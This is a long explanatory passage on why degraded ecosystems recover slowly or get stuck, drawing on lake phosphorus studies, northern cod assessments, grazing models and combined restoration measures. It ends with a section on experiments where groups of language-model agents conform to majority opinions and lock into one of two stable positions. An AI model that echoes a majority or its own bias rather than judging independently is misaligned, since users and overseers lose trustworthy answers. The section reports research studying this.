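When less phosphorus flows into a lake, phosphorus stored in the mud begins to return to the water. Sondergaard, Jensen and Jeppesen (2001), in *Retention and Internal Loading of Phosphorus in Shallow, Eutrophic Lakes*, describe how concentrations then rise in summer, and the lake may lose more phosphorus than it receives for most of the season. Someone who samples only in summer could conclude that the cut has failed.

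Phosphorus stored in the mud delays recovery but does not create a second stable state. Suppose the mud releases 0.5 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year, and half of the releasable store disappears every five years. After 15 years the release will have fallen to about 0.06 grams on its own, whereas a self-reinforcing loop does not fade in this way. If phosphorus in the water falls year after year at a constant inflow, waiting is reasonable. If it has settled at the level the equation predicts and the water is still murky several years later, either the inflow is still too high or something other than stored phosphorus is keeping the water murky.

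The phosphorus stored in the mud drains only if the inflow is low enough. *Climate factors increasing in importance for internal P dynamics* (2025) describes a large lake where the inflow stayed above the critical level for recovery. Phosphorus release from the mud rose from 243 to 577 milligrams per square metre a year, and the share of the lake's phosphorus that came from the mud rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Warmer water was the strongest influence on the release, followed by the continuing inflow. Managers who cut the inflow too little can therefore end up with a larger problem than they had before.

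Estimates of how long lakes take to recover vary widely. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) describes a modelling study in which the water became noticeably clearer as soon as the nutrient inflow fell, but heavy algal growth and zones without oxygen persisted for decades or even more than a century. Phosphorus reached a new balance much sooner in most of the 35 lakes, within 10 to 15 years. These times are not directly comparable, because a lake can reach that balance and still have too many algae. The order of events also differed at Veluwe, where algae declined first and the water cleared 17 years later.

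### Northern cod after the 1992 closure

Cod off eastern Newfoundland and southern Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world, with a peak catch of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock shrank through the 1970s, partly recovered in the 1980s, and collapsed in the early 1990s. Canada closed the fishery in 1992. The spawning stock (the total weight of mature fish) reached its lowest point in 1995.

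The moratorium did not end all fishing. Limited inshore fishing continued in most years, and fishing mortality dropped again when the government closed an inshore fishery in 2003. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the fishing mortality rate for cod aged five and over has been below 0.05 since 2004. A rate of m kills a share 1 − e^(−m) of the fish in a year, so fishing has killed less than 5 per cent of these cod annually. The deepest cut in fishing pressure therefore came about 12 years after the official closure.

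Even then, the spawning stock did not recover steadily. It grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, hardly changed until 2024, and then rose again. The table gives the latest estimates and two columns calculated from them.

| Year | Spawning stock, thousand tonnes | Multiple of the limit reference point | Share of older cod dying of natural causes | Young fish per kg of spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
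| 2022 | 284 | 1.20 | 32% | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 291 | 1.22 | 27% | 3.4 |
| 2024 | 338 | 1.42 | 20% | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 449 | 1.89 | 23% | 2.6 |
| 2026 | 542 | 2.28 | not yet known | 2.3 |

The delay was mainly due to cod dying of causes other than fishing. Natural mortality peaked at a rate of 2.5 around 1992–94, equivalent to losing 92 per cent of the older fish in a year. Since 1995 it has averaged 0.47, or 37 per cent a year. From 2004, fishing accounted for only about a tenth of deaths in an average year, so stopping it altogether would have made little difference.

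Much of this mortality seems linked to the supply of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. Capelin collapsed in 1991, during a period of extreme cold and heavy fishing, and have never returned to their earlier numbers. Natural mortality among cod has risen when capelin were relatively scarce, and the assessment attributes most of it since 2010 to capelin availability. In 2024 and 2025 capelin were close to their highest level since the collapse, and cod increased. Fisheries and Oceans Canada says the causes of the largest changes in mortality are not fully understood, but the record fits a second driver, a shortage of food, better than a trap created by low cod numbers.

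### Whether northern cod has recovered

Canada reopened the commercial northern cod fishery in 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the spawning stock at 2.0 times the limit reference point, the level below which a stock is in the Critical Zone. The 2026 assessment put it at 2.3 times the limit, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 3.7. The Healthy Zone begins at twice the limit, and there is a 70 per cent probability that the stock is in it.

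These labels have improved faster than the stock. The limit is 40 per cent of the biomass that would give the largest sustainable catch, and scientists have revised that biomass downwards as their estimates of mortality, growth and other factors changed. The campaign group Oceana Canada objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) that the same amount of fish counted as critically depleted only a few years ago. The official assessment concedes much of this, stating that the stock's apparent status has tended to improve more than the change in biomass alone would support.

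The estimated spawning stock also rose by 60 per cent between 2024 and 2026, although Oceana Canada attributes some of the improvement to upward revisions of the estimates. The assessment team also dropped tagging data from 2020 onwards, because fishers were returning fewer tags than expected and the data conflicted with surveys and catches. Nobody yet knows what caused these problems. It is reasonable to conclude that the stock is growing, but the evidence that it is healthy is weaker.

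Nearby stocks have done worse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada has placed the cod south of Newfoundland in the Critical Zone every year since 2000. Cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence have been in that zone since 1990 and were at 30 per cent of their limit in 2025 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026). Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026) puts a third stock, off south-western Nova Scotia, at 24 per cent of its limit. Cod can stay scarce for decades, but these figures do not by themselves show that reducing fishing failed to help, because they do not include how much fishing fell.

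### How often fish stocks recover

In *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes* (2000), Jeffrey Hutchings examined 90 fish stocks and found very little evidence of rapid recovery after long declines. Many stocks of cod, haddock and other species had recovered little or not at all 15 years after losing 45 to 99 per cent of their breeding fish. Herring and their relatives were a possible exception.

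In *Resilience and recovery of overexploited marine populations* (2013), Philipp Neubauer and colleagues found that moderately overfished stocks could recover quickly once fishing fell. Long and intense overfishing made recovery slower and much less predictable, especially for collapsed stocks.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The count of stocks that stayed low includes some that people kept overfishing, so it can't show how well cutting fishing works. Both studies also found that the most depleted stocks had trouble recovering. It is therefore better to cut fishing early, while recovery is still fairly predictable.

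One possible explanation for the trouble at low numbers is depensation, which means that growth per head falls when a population becomes small. Usually the opposite happens, because the survivors have more food and space. A simple equation for strong depensation is

(1/N) dN/dt = r(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

where N is the number of fish, r sets the speed of growth, K is the population the environment can support and A is a threshold. Below A, growth per head is negative even without fishing. A closure that begins after the stock has fallen below A can't save it, so the fishery is like a lake in which no cut in inflow would be enough. Weaker depensation only slows growth at low numbers, and a closure still works, given time.

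Predators can produce this effect. If seals eat 20,000 tonnes of cod a year regardless of the stock's size, they take 2 per cent of a million-tonne stock but 40 per cent of a 50,000-tonne stock. Scattered fish may also have difficulty finding mates.

In the best-known test for depensation, Ransom Myers and colleagues in 1995 compared the number of spawners with the number of surviving young in 128 stocks and found significant depensation in only three. But such a test can miss extra deaths among adults, which matter most in the seal example. In 2019, Rachel Neuenhoff and colleagues attributed the continued decline of cod in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence to depensation caused by predation.

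Northern cod do not fit the strong version. The stock grew from its 1995 low, and it grew faster between 2010 and 2016 than in the following years, when it was larger. In the table, young fish per kilogram of spawners fall as the stock grows, as expected without depensation. This is weak evidence, because the estimates are uncertain and the assessment model already assumes a relationship between spawners and young. Depensation may have slowed the early recovery, but food explains the timing better.

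### Destocking dry grassland

When land managers remove livestock, dry grassland can respond as slowly as fish stocks do when governments close fisheries. Ratajczak, D'Odorico and colleagues report in *The interactive effects of press/pulse intensity and duration on regime shifts* that shrubland in the northern Chihuahuan Desert has persisted for more than 50 years even though grazing, which helped to create it, has declined significantly.

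This record does not fully test exclusion because grazing was reduced, not stopped. Thomas Valone and colleagues provided a closer test in south-eastern Arizona in their 2002 paper, *Timescale of perennial grass recovery in desertified arid grasslands following livestock removal*. They found more perennial grass inside a fence that had kept livestock out for 39 years than outside it. They found no such difference after 20 years, so a manager who judged the fences then would have concluded that they had failed.

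Recovery was much faster where heavy grazing had been brief. In the New Mexico experiment described earlier, half of the grazed paddocks had more grass eight years after the cattle left than before they came. Ratajczak and colleagues suggest that four years of heavy grazing was too short for the damage to become self-sustaining. The grass would also recover if this grassland had only one stable state, so the result does not prove their explanation.

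### Why a deeper cut can be shorter

Ratajczak and colleagues used a standard grazing model to study how the length and the strength of a change in the driver work together:

dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

V is the amount of vegetation, r its growth rate, K the most vegetation the land can support and c the grazing pressure. Grazing removes a larger share of sparse vegetation than of dense vegetation, so for some values of c the model has both a grassy state and a bare one.

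The simulations modelled the shift from the good state to the bad one. When grazing rose by about half, the grassland recovered if the extra grazing lasted ten years but not if it lasted longer. With stronger grazing, the longest period from which the grassland could recover shortened, then levelled off at around five years. Slow-growing vegetation collapsed sooner. The same pattern appeared in four other models, including two of lakes.

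Managers want the opposite change, and the same equation can be used to calculate how long destocking must last. The table assumes r = 0.7 a year, K = 10 and a usual grazing pressure of c = 1.4, which resumes after destocking. As with the general formula given earlier, destocking has to last until the system passes the threshold.

| Cut in grazing | Shortest time it must last |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | no length of time is enough |
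| 14 per cent | 27 years |
| 29 per cent | 7.7 years |
| 50 per cent | 3.8 years |
| 100 per cent | 1.8 years |

In the model, increasing destocking from 14 to 29 per cent shortens recovery by nearly 20 years, while increasing it from 50 to 100 per cent shortens it by only two. These recovery times are much too short for real desert shrubland, because the model includes only vegetation and grazing. It omits the lost soil and established shrubs that can delay recovery for decades, so its relative recovery times are a better guide than the absolute ones.

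Field experiments support the basic idea, though few have tested it directly. On a Minnesota prairie, researchers fertilised plots with nitrogen from 1982 and stopped after ten years in half of them. Where they had added 95 to 270 kilograms per hectare a year, the number of plant species had fallen from about 11 to fewer than 6 in each small plot, and it did not recover in the next two decades. Soil nitrate returned to normal within a few years, so leftover nitrate cannot explain the lack of recovery. Dead leaves from invading grasses shaded out the native plants. Where researchers had added only 20 to 54 kilograms, the lost species returned soon after the fertilising stopped. After 20 years, though, plots that kept receiving these smaller amounts had about as few species as the heavily fertilised ones.

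In Kansas, managers largely kept fire out of a 40-hectare area of prairie for more than 20 years, and shrubs spread. They then reversed this driver by burning the area every year from 2001. By 2006 most of the 40 monitoring plots had almost no shrubs, but six had more than 50 per cent shrub cover, which an average for the whole area would have hidden. Established shrubs shade out the grass that fuels a fire, and they resprout after burning.

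### Telling slow success from failure

Before managers judge how a system responded, they need to check how far the driver was reduced. The northern cod fishery closed in 1992, but the fishing rate was very low only from 2004, and many of the 35 lakes still had too much phosphorus when the studies ended. A system's failure to recover after a small cut is weak evidence about what a large cut would do.

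The choice of what to measure, and when, also matters. In shallow lakes, phosphorus and algae usually decline in spring and autumn before they decline in summer. Jeppesen and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring all year, although many countries sample lakes only in summer. At Veluwe, records of water clarity alone would have shown no benefit for years, although chlorophyll had already fallen by three quarters. Measuring how much of the murkiness came from algae and how much from mud showed that the nutrient cut had reduced the algae and that bream were a sensible next target. For cod, separating natural deaths from fishing deaths showed that a stricter closure would add little while food was short.

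Differences between sites can be an early sign of recovery. Recovery at Veluwe began in shallow stonewort beds, and measurements taken only in the deep shipping channel would not have shown it. In the grazing simulations, differences between patches were greatest about halfway through a collapse, because some patches changed sooner than others. The same should often be true during a recovery, though Ratajczak and colleagues did not test that. If a few sites keep improving while the average hardly changes, it is worth giving the cut more time. If every site has stayed the same for longer than the slowest store takes to drain, the cut probably needs to be combined with another measure.

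Whatever managers measure, they should use the same standard throughout. Northern cod moved out of the Critical Zone partly because the zone's boundary changed. The 2026 assessment recalculates the earlier years with the new boundary, which makes the real change easier to see, but absolute tonnage is still the safest figure to compare.

### What it costs to stop early

In a system with two stable states, all the gains from a cut can be lost if it ends just before the system crosses the threshold. In the grazing model, a rancher who halves the herd for three years instead of four bears most of the cost, but the land returns to bare ground. Stopping early in a system with one stable state mainly delays recovery.

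From late 1984, a treatment plant removed phosphorus from the main inflow of Lake Tegel in Berlin, eventually cutting that source 40-fold. Phosphorus in the lake fell from about 700 micrograms per litre to between 35 and 40 within ten years. Then, to save money, the operators roughly halved the flow of treated water between 1997 and 2002, and more river water, which was rich in phosphorus, entered the lake. This set the recovery back by about five years, as long as the reduced flow had lasted. The lake recovered after the operators increased the flow again, and underwater plants now grow down to depths of 6 to 8 metres.

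Authorised removals of northern cod doubled from 21,317 tonnes in the first season after the reopening to 42,867 in the second. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates a 21 per cent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if nobody catches any cod. The chance rises to 36 per cent at the current level of removals and 53 per cent at twice that level. These projections assume that capelin stay about as plentiful as in 2024–26, which were good years by recent standards, so the same catch would be riskier if capelin declined. Cod have also become smaller for their age, and each tonne now contains more fish.

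A driver cut can sometimes be eased after recovery. In Lake Veluwe, the plants did not return until phosphorus fell below 0.10 milligrams per litre. Once stoneworts covered much of the lake, Ibelings and colleagues judged that it could stay clear at 0.10 to 0.15 milligrams per litre, provided that managers also looked after the plants, mussels and fish. Easing the cut to that range ten years earlier could have prevented the recovery.

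## Changing the feedbacks and combining measures

Lake Veluwe recovered after managers cut its nutrient inflow and fishers thinned out its bream, but nobody knows whether either measure alone would have been enough. Lasting recoveries often follow a combination of measures like this. Because every extra measure costs money, a manager needs to know which process now keeps the bad state going and in what order to act.

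### Finding the process to weaken

*Alternative states and positive feedbacks in restoration ecology* (Suding, Gross and Houseman, 2004) describes the traditional way to restore degraded land. Managers bring back the old physical conditions, or the old pattern of fire, flood or grazing, and rely on plants and animals to return by themselves. This can fail where strong feedbacks link the living things on a site to its soil, water and nutrients. The obstacles listed in the paper include changes in how a landscape is connected, loss of native species, new dominant or invasive species, altered feeding relationships, and the effects of all these on nutrient cycles.

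The table pairs such obstacles with cheap field tests, on the model of the hectare of Lake Wingra that researchers closed off to carp.

| Obstacle | Typical sign | Small test | Lasting measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored nutrients | phosphorus rises every summer although little flows in | treat the mud inside an enclosure | bind or dredge the phosphorus |
| Missing native species | light and water are adequate, but no seedlings appear | keep trays of mud or soil in good light and count seedlings | replant |
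| Altered feeding | seedlings or young predators appear, then vanish | fence out the animals that eat or crowd them | keep those animals scarce |
| A dominant or invasive plant | dead leaves shade the ground | rake or mow a few plots | regular mowing, burning or grazing |
| Water and soil running off | bare patches join up | lay low barriers on a few plots | barriers until plants hold the soil |

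Testing one process at a time can miss the combined effect of two. Holmgren (2003), in *Facing the Desertification Challenge in a Climatically Fluctuating World*, notes that tree seedlings on dry land often face both heavy grazing and a lack of water, and that easing only one is often not enough. An experiment needs at least four plots to show this: one left alone, one fenced, one watered, and one both fenced and watered.

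Such tests can identify the process to weaken but rarely show how much to weaken it. Sha, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Alternative stable states and ecological restoration*, twenty years after the work of Suding and colleagues, that correctly identifying the recovery threshold was still an unmet need.

### Binding phosphorus and replanting

Schwandter See, a German lake of 16.5 hectares, was murky in the 1990s, with only sparse hornwort and pondweed. In 2002 managers added aluminium sulphate, which forms flakes that take up phosphate, sink and cover the mud. Plants covered the entire lake from 2003 to 2010. Then people stocked it with carp, and it was murky again from 2011. The treatment had dealt with stored phosphorus but could not protect the plants from fish that dig in the mud. The lake is one of 49 cases, described below, in *Response of Submerged Macrophyte Communities to External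 and Internal Restoration Measures* (Hilt, Alirangues Nuñez and colleagues, 2018).

A binder also has a limited capacity. Suppose a treatment can hold 10 grams of phosphorus per square metre. If the mud gains 0.5 grams per square metre a year from the inflow, the binder lasts 20 years, but at 1.5 grams it lasts less than seven. Reducing the phosphorus inflow first therefore makes each treatment last longer.

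At Lyngsø, restorers combined a phosphorus binder with the removal of 70 per cent of the fish. Nutrients fell, the water cleared and plants spread. *Pelagic niche shift by fishes following restorations of a eutrophic lake* also reports that roach and perch ate less dead matter and more plants and plant-dwelling animals. Fish that feed among plants probably stir up less mud, so the treatment probably weakened a second link in the feedback loop that keeps the water murky. Because restorers used the two measures together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

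Before paying for replanting, managers can test the mud for living seeds. Stonewort spores and the seeds of other water plants can survive for up to 150 years, and mud from even badly degraded lakes has produced seedlings in such tests. If none appear, managers can plant inside cages that keep out birds and plant-eating fish. Plants need to cover about 20 per cent of a lake, on average, to reduce its algae markedly, so the planted area has to be large (3.2 hectares in a 16-hectare lake like Væng). Early in a recovery, plants often grow only to a depth of about a metre, so a lake with few areas that shallow may need clearer water before replanting can help.

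### Getting young predators past the bottleneck

Lake Takvatn is the clearest field example of protecting young predators from the fish that suppress them. Thinning out the crowded char let more young trout grow large enough to eat char.

Slow growth can greatly reduce the number of young trout that survive to the size at which they eat fish. Suppose half of the young trout die each year. If they take three years to reach that size, 12.5 per cent survive. If crowding doubles the time to six years, only 1.6 per cent do. Relieving the crowding would then produce eight times as many large trout from the same number of young.

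Removing a species can thus help others that it does not eat. *Networks in Motion* (2012) describes a related result from food-web models, in which suppressing particular species stops a chain of extinctions and saves most or all of the others. Managers can also stock predators that have already outgrown the bottleneck, but the benefit lasts only if the next generation can outgrow it without further stocking.

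### What 49 shallow lakes needed

The best evidence on combined measures comes from Hilt and colleagues, who compared shallow lakes in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom. All had turned murky and lost most of their underwater plants. In 21 cases, managers only cut the nutrient inflow. The other 28 cases involved changes inside the lake, mostly the removal of fish or mud, sometimes with a nutrient cut as well. Five of the 28 had natural fish kills.

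The table gives the median for each group. Phosphorus is in milligrams per litre and visibility, measured with a Secchi disc, in metres.

| Group and condition | Phosphorus, spring | Phosphorus, summer | Visibility, spring | Visibility, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrient cut: murky | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Nutrient cut: partly recovered | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| Nutrient cut: lastingly clear | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 1.12 |
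| In-lake measures: before | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| In-lake measures: clear period | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

After a nutrient cut, many lakes went through a stage in which they were clear in spring but murky in summer. This stage lasted about 20 years in Lake Müggelsee, Lake Veluwe and the Eemmeer. Fennel pondweed dominated two thirds of the lakes at this stage. It withstands waves in the shallows, sprouts early from energy-rich tubers and finishes its life cycle by early summer. Then a film of algae grows on its leaves and shades them, the plants die back, and floating algae take over. Snails and insect larvae could graze the film off, but fish eat these grazers and can stay numerous for years after a nutrient cut.

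In-lake measures usually worked faster and cleared the water in summer as well as in spring, but many of these lakes turned murky again within a few years. One or two fast-growing plants, such as waterweed or hornwort, often took over and then suddenly collapsed, as at Væng and Zwemlust. Stoneworts seem less prone to this.

Only six of the 21 lakes with a nutrient cut and four of the 28 with in-lake measures became lastingly clear with varied plants. Even these rates are probably too high for lakes in general, because the researchers chose familiar lakes where restoration had at least partly worked. The later history of several lakes is also unknown.

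The six successes are weak evidence that nutrient cuts alone work. One of them, Lake Wolderwijd, cleared after managers removed fish, and the study counts it among the successes in both groups. The fish community had also changed in Veluwe and Galenbecker See, and invading quagga mussels were filtering the water in Müggelsee. That leaves two lakes, and one of them, Großer Varchentiner See, has only one clear year on record, 2016.

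Two of the four in-lake successes also combined fish removal with other measures. Managers had flushed Wolderwijd with nutrient-poor water before removing its fish. At Cockshoot Broad in England, they cut the lake off from a nutrient-rich river, dug out mud and removed fish repeatedly. Fish removal is the only measure listed for the other two, Loenderveense Plas and Ormesby Great Broad.

Hilt and colleagues conclude that lasting recovery requires a lower nutrient inflow, usually together with some change inside the lake. In their data, recovery lasted only when phosphorus was about 0.05 milligrams per litre in both spring and summer, half the level at which plants returned to Veluwe. Clear water can still last for years at much higher levels, as in Noorddiep, a small Dutch lake that stayed clear for at least eight years at 0.25 milligrams per litre after fish removal.

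The team also used PCLake, a detailed computer model of a shallow lake, to find the phosphorus inflow at which each condition occurs. They ran it from a clear start and a murky start at each inflow, and treated a difference in outcome as hysteresis. The model lake, two metres deep, was murky all summer above 1.3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day and clear all season below 1.06. Between the two it was clear only in spring. A lake that is clear only in spring may therefore need a further cut of less than a fifth to stay clear all season. The lower threshold is about 0.39 grams per square metre per year, less than a third of what Lake Væng receives, though Væng flushes faster than the model lake and can tolerate more.

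### Small doses of several measures

Swarzędzkie Lake, on the edge of Poznań in Poland, received raw sewage until 1991 and still had heavy algal blooms 20 years later. In autumn 2011 managers began three mild treatments at once, described in *Zooplankton changes during bottom-up and top-down control due to sustainable restoration* (Rosińska, Romanowicz-Brzozowska and colleagues, 2019). The managers added small doses of iron sulphate and magnesium chloride several times a year to bind phosphorus. Because iron releases phosphorus where oxygen runs out, they used a wind-driven aerator to keep oxygen near the mud. For the third treatment, they removed 700 kilograms of fish and stocked young pike four times.

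The cyanobacterial bloom disappeared in summer 2012 but returned in 2013. That year was hot, phosphorus was high, fish removal had lapsed and the managers had stocked too few predators. They then intensified fish removal and predator stocking, phosphorus fell, and there was little algae in summer 2014. Over the whole period, chlorophyll fell by at least half, but average visibility rose only from 1.0 to 1.3 metres.

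The fish removal amounted to 7.5 kilograms per hectare, far below the Danish guideline of 200, so it probably did little by itself. The study had one year of data before treatment and no untreated lake for comparison, so it cannot separate the effects of the three measures from those of the weather. The results do suggest that mild treatment has to continue. Rosińska and colleagues prefer it to dredging or heavy chemical doses, which act quickly but may wear off soon and can eliminate valuable species.

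### Which measure should come first

The cubic model introduced earlier shows how much the order can matter. With the driver at μ = 0, a shock of 0.9 falls short of the threshold. If the manager first raises μ to 0.2, which means less pressure, the same shock succeeds easily. If the shock comes first, it leaves the system at x = −0.1, and the system starts to slide back. The manager then has 0.76 time units, or about a year and a half at the two years per unit assumed earlier, to raise μ to 0.2 before x drops below the new threshold of −0.21. Removing fish two years before the nutrient cut would therefore have no lasting effect, while removing them after it would work.

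A shock can also speed up recovery after a cut in the driver large enough to eliminate the bad state. At μ = 0.4, the system takes 18.9 time units (about 38 years) to move from x = −1 to x = 1. An initial shock of 0.8, which would be too small to work without the cut, reduces this to 2.3 time units (less than 5 years). Fish removal can therefore be worth paying for even in a lake that has only one stable state left.

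*Short-term decisions in lake restoration have long-term consequences for water quality* simulated nutrient cuts, trawling for fish and planting, and found that combining measures worked better. This held even when anglers kept taking the pike that would have helped the lake recover. The model assumes that the lake has two stable states and that a few equations describe it well enough, so the results support combining measures in general more than they support any exact schedule.

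A similar order applies to networks whose parts support one another. Sanhedrai and colleagues (2022), in *Reviving a failed network through microscopic interventions*, studied networks that stay inactive after somebody repairs the damage that shut them down. One of their examples, a model of genes that activate each other, is

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢᵃ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼʰ/(1 + xⱼʰ)

Here xᵢ is the activity of gene i, and Wᵢⱼ is the strength with which gene j activates it. The exponent a sets how activity decays, and h sets how sharply a gene responds to its neighbours. If every gene is inactive, the sum is zero, so no gene becomes active again.

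The method has two steps. "Restructuring" changes the feedbacks by adding or strengthening links until activity can spread. "Reigniting" holds one part at a high level until the rest become active, then releases it. In a sparse network, where a typical neighbour had about three other links, no level of activity in a single gene could restart the system. With ten such links, holding one gene at an activity of 1.1 revived the whole network, but holding it at 0.9 did not.

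The team also simulated a damaged community of 568 species of gut bacteria. Boosting one of them, *Pseudomonas putida*, failed because competition with other species blocked the recovery. The same boost revived the community when the team also simulated supplements of glucose, pantothenic acid (a vitamin) and nitrate, the three nutrients that caused the most competition.

The method's predictions are exact only if most links between the parts are helpful, the links are close to random, and the equations for how the parts respond are known. The method still worked for the bacteria, which don't meet the first two conditions, but only in simulation. Lakes have a lot of predation and competition, and their equations are less well known, so managers can use the method's order of steps but not its numerical predictions.

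### Wet years on dry land

Sometimes the weather eases the pressure on an ecosystem without human intervention. In *El Niño as a Window of Opportunity*, Holmgren and Scheffer (2001) proposed using unusually wet years to restore degraded dry land. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that returns every three to six years and lasts about a year, can bring some regions four to ten times their normal rain. In their graphical model, plants can recover under heavier grazing when there is more water. Fencing out grazers might therefore start a recovery in a wet year even if it would do nothing in a normal one.

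The grazing model used earlier for destocking gives a rough estimate of the benefit of combining measures. At normal growth rates, land without any livestock takes 1.8 years to pass the threshold. If rain doubles the growth rate, the wet spell must last 1.9 years with the usual livestock present, but only 0.9 years without livestock. In the model, a single wet year is therefore enough only if the livestock are also removed.

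The recovery lasts only if the land has two stable states and the new plants can survive ordinary grazing in dry years. Holmgren argues that grown trees tolerate grazing better than seedlings do and shelter new seedlings. Managers also need a forecast some months ahead and must keep animals out when grass is plentiful. Farmers tend to add cattle after good rain, and wild grazers multiply, which can leave the land worse than before.

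In *Herbivory and plant growth rate determine the success of El Niño Southern Oscillation-driven tree establishment* (2006), Holmgren, López and colleagues tested the idea with native *Prosopis* trees in Peru and Chile. Tree rings from north-west Peru showed that, between 1980 and 2001, an average El Niño year produced about twice as many new trees as other years. They found no such link in north-central Chile.

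Researchers watered plots to imitate an El Niño year and fenced half of them against small animals. In Chile, all the nine-month-old nursery plants inside the fences survived the first six months, but rabbits and hares left only 3.6 per cent alive outside. In Peru, where the main plant-eaters were lizards, 31 per cent of unprotected seedlings survived.

A separate experiment varied how much water fenced seedlings received. In Peru, over 85 per cent of seedlings survived six months on 27 millimetres of rain, and more water made no clear difference, so protection mattered more to young seedlings there than timing did. In Chile, all seedlings planted at two weeks old died within a year if they received less than 500 millimetres of water, and only 8 per cent survived with more. Very few years are that wet, so planting older nursery trees is a better plan than waiting for one. None of these experiments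 lasted long enough to show that a forest would maintain itself.

Managers can also concentrate the rain that falls. Where bare ground has replaced plants, water runs off and carries soil and seeds with it, so seedlings cannot establish and the ground stays bare. Low barriers across the slope break this loop by holding the water, soil and seeds in place. Plants can need a lot of water, though. The Chilean site gets about 145 millimetres of rain in an average year. If 30 per cent of that runs off, each planted patch would need the runoff from an area eight times its size to reach 500 millimetres. Grasses that need less water would need smaller catchments.

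### Deciding what to do and when to stop

Managers should cut the driver first if they can and if nothing needed for recovery will be lost during the wait. They should set the target in advance. For a shallow lake, the cases collected by Hilt and colleagues suggest a target of about 0.05 milligrams of phosphorus per litre in spring and summer.

Clearer water in spring is a reason to keep going, even if summers stay murky. Paul Hanson, who led the Lake Mendota modelling at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that apparent resistance to improvement can be a step towards recovery. Another measure should be added once phosphorus has stopped falling and nothing in the lake has improved for several years. If phosphorus is still above the target, the next step should include a deeper cut in phosphorus.

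**An immediate shock** makes sense if waiting would lose the last seed bank, the last adult predators or the remaining soil, or if a rare wet year is about to begin. Managers then have to reduce the driver quickly. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Time is of essence when restoring ecosystems* (2020) notes that models of such shifts usually assume that people act immediately, which they do not. It reports simulations of late policies for a polluted lake, in which social pressure could speed up both the policy and the recovery. If a nutrient law will take five years to pass, removing fish early can save plants or seeds, but the lake will probably slip back. If it does so before the driver falls, managers should wait for the driver to fall before applying another shock, unless waiting again risks losing something irreplaceable.

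Managers can **repeat the shock as maintenance** if nobody can cut the driver far enough and the good years justify the effort. At Lake Væng, where groundwater supplies much of the phosphorus, removing 175 to 250 kilograms of fish per hectare once every ten years would average 280 to 400 kilograms a year for the whole lake. Cockshoot Broad is only 5.5 hectares, but managers still removed fish there in about 14 of the 20 years from 1989 to 2008, and it stayed clear throughout.

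Small permanent interventions may work better than occasional large ones. In the network models of *Sustaining a network by controlling a fraction of nodes* (2022), permanently holding a small share of the nodes at a chosen level can eliminate the failed state. Permanently limiting carp numbers or fencing off a few plant beds might do the same in a lake, though the models covered cells, nerve cells and magnetic spins rather than lakes.

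Managers should use test nets or plant surveys to decide when to repeat a treatment, because visible murkiness appears too late to guide the decision. They should stop if each treatment is followed by a shorter good period than the last, or if it harms other species, as the yearly herbicide did at Lake Ellwood.

**Accepting the new state** makes sense if the driver cannot fall far enough, tests have found no feedback that managers can change, and maintenance costs more than the good years are worth. Holding the driver down is still worthwhile, since a further rise could make things worse. Accepting the new state may also mean settling for partial recovery. For example, a lake that is clear only in spring can keep its pondweed beds for 20 years, and those plants can spread if the inflow ever falls further. If people at Lake Christina will not lower the dam or cut the nutrients, they can pay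 for regular fish kills or live with a murky lake.

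## What experiments with AI agent populations show

Researchers can start identical copies of a group of AI agents from different points and see where each copy settles, a test that lakes are usually too large for. The experiments so far use small groups and simple tasks, and most study how a group enters a bad state rather than how it leaves one.

### Fifty agents and two opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents that all used the same language model. Each agent held one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49, and asked which it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and did not see its own previous choice. The prompt gave it no reason to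 agree with the others.

With Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the team tested "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split consistently moved to self-identification. When only 15 of the 50 agents started with self-identification, some runs ended with it and others with biological sex classification. When only five did, nearly every run ended with biological sex classification. The group therefore had two stable states, and the threshold between them was near 15 agents starting with self-identification.

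The same model always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, even from a very unfavourable start. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, always returned to self-identification. So whether a group can get stuck depends on both the model and the question.

### The boundary between one stable state and two

The team then measured how an agent's choice depends on what it sees. To get the balance of opinion, m, they subtracted the number of B supporters from the number of A supporters and divided the result by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to +1, when everyone holds A. The probability that an agent picks A is

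P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, so P rises from 0 to 1. Conformity strength, β, sets how closely an agent follows the majority, and at β = 0 the agent picks at random. The bias, h, is positive if the model favours A and negative if it favours B. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent picks A 60 per cent of the time when it sees an even split, but only 3 per cent when it sees unanimous support for B.

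This curve fitted almost every combination of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

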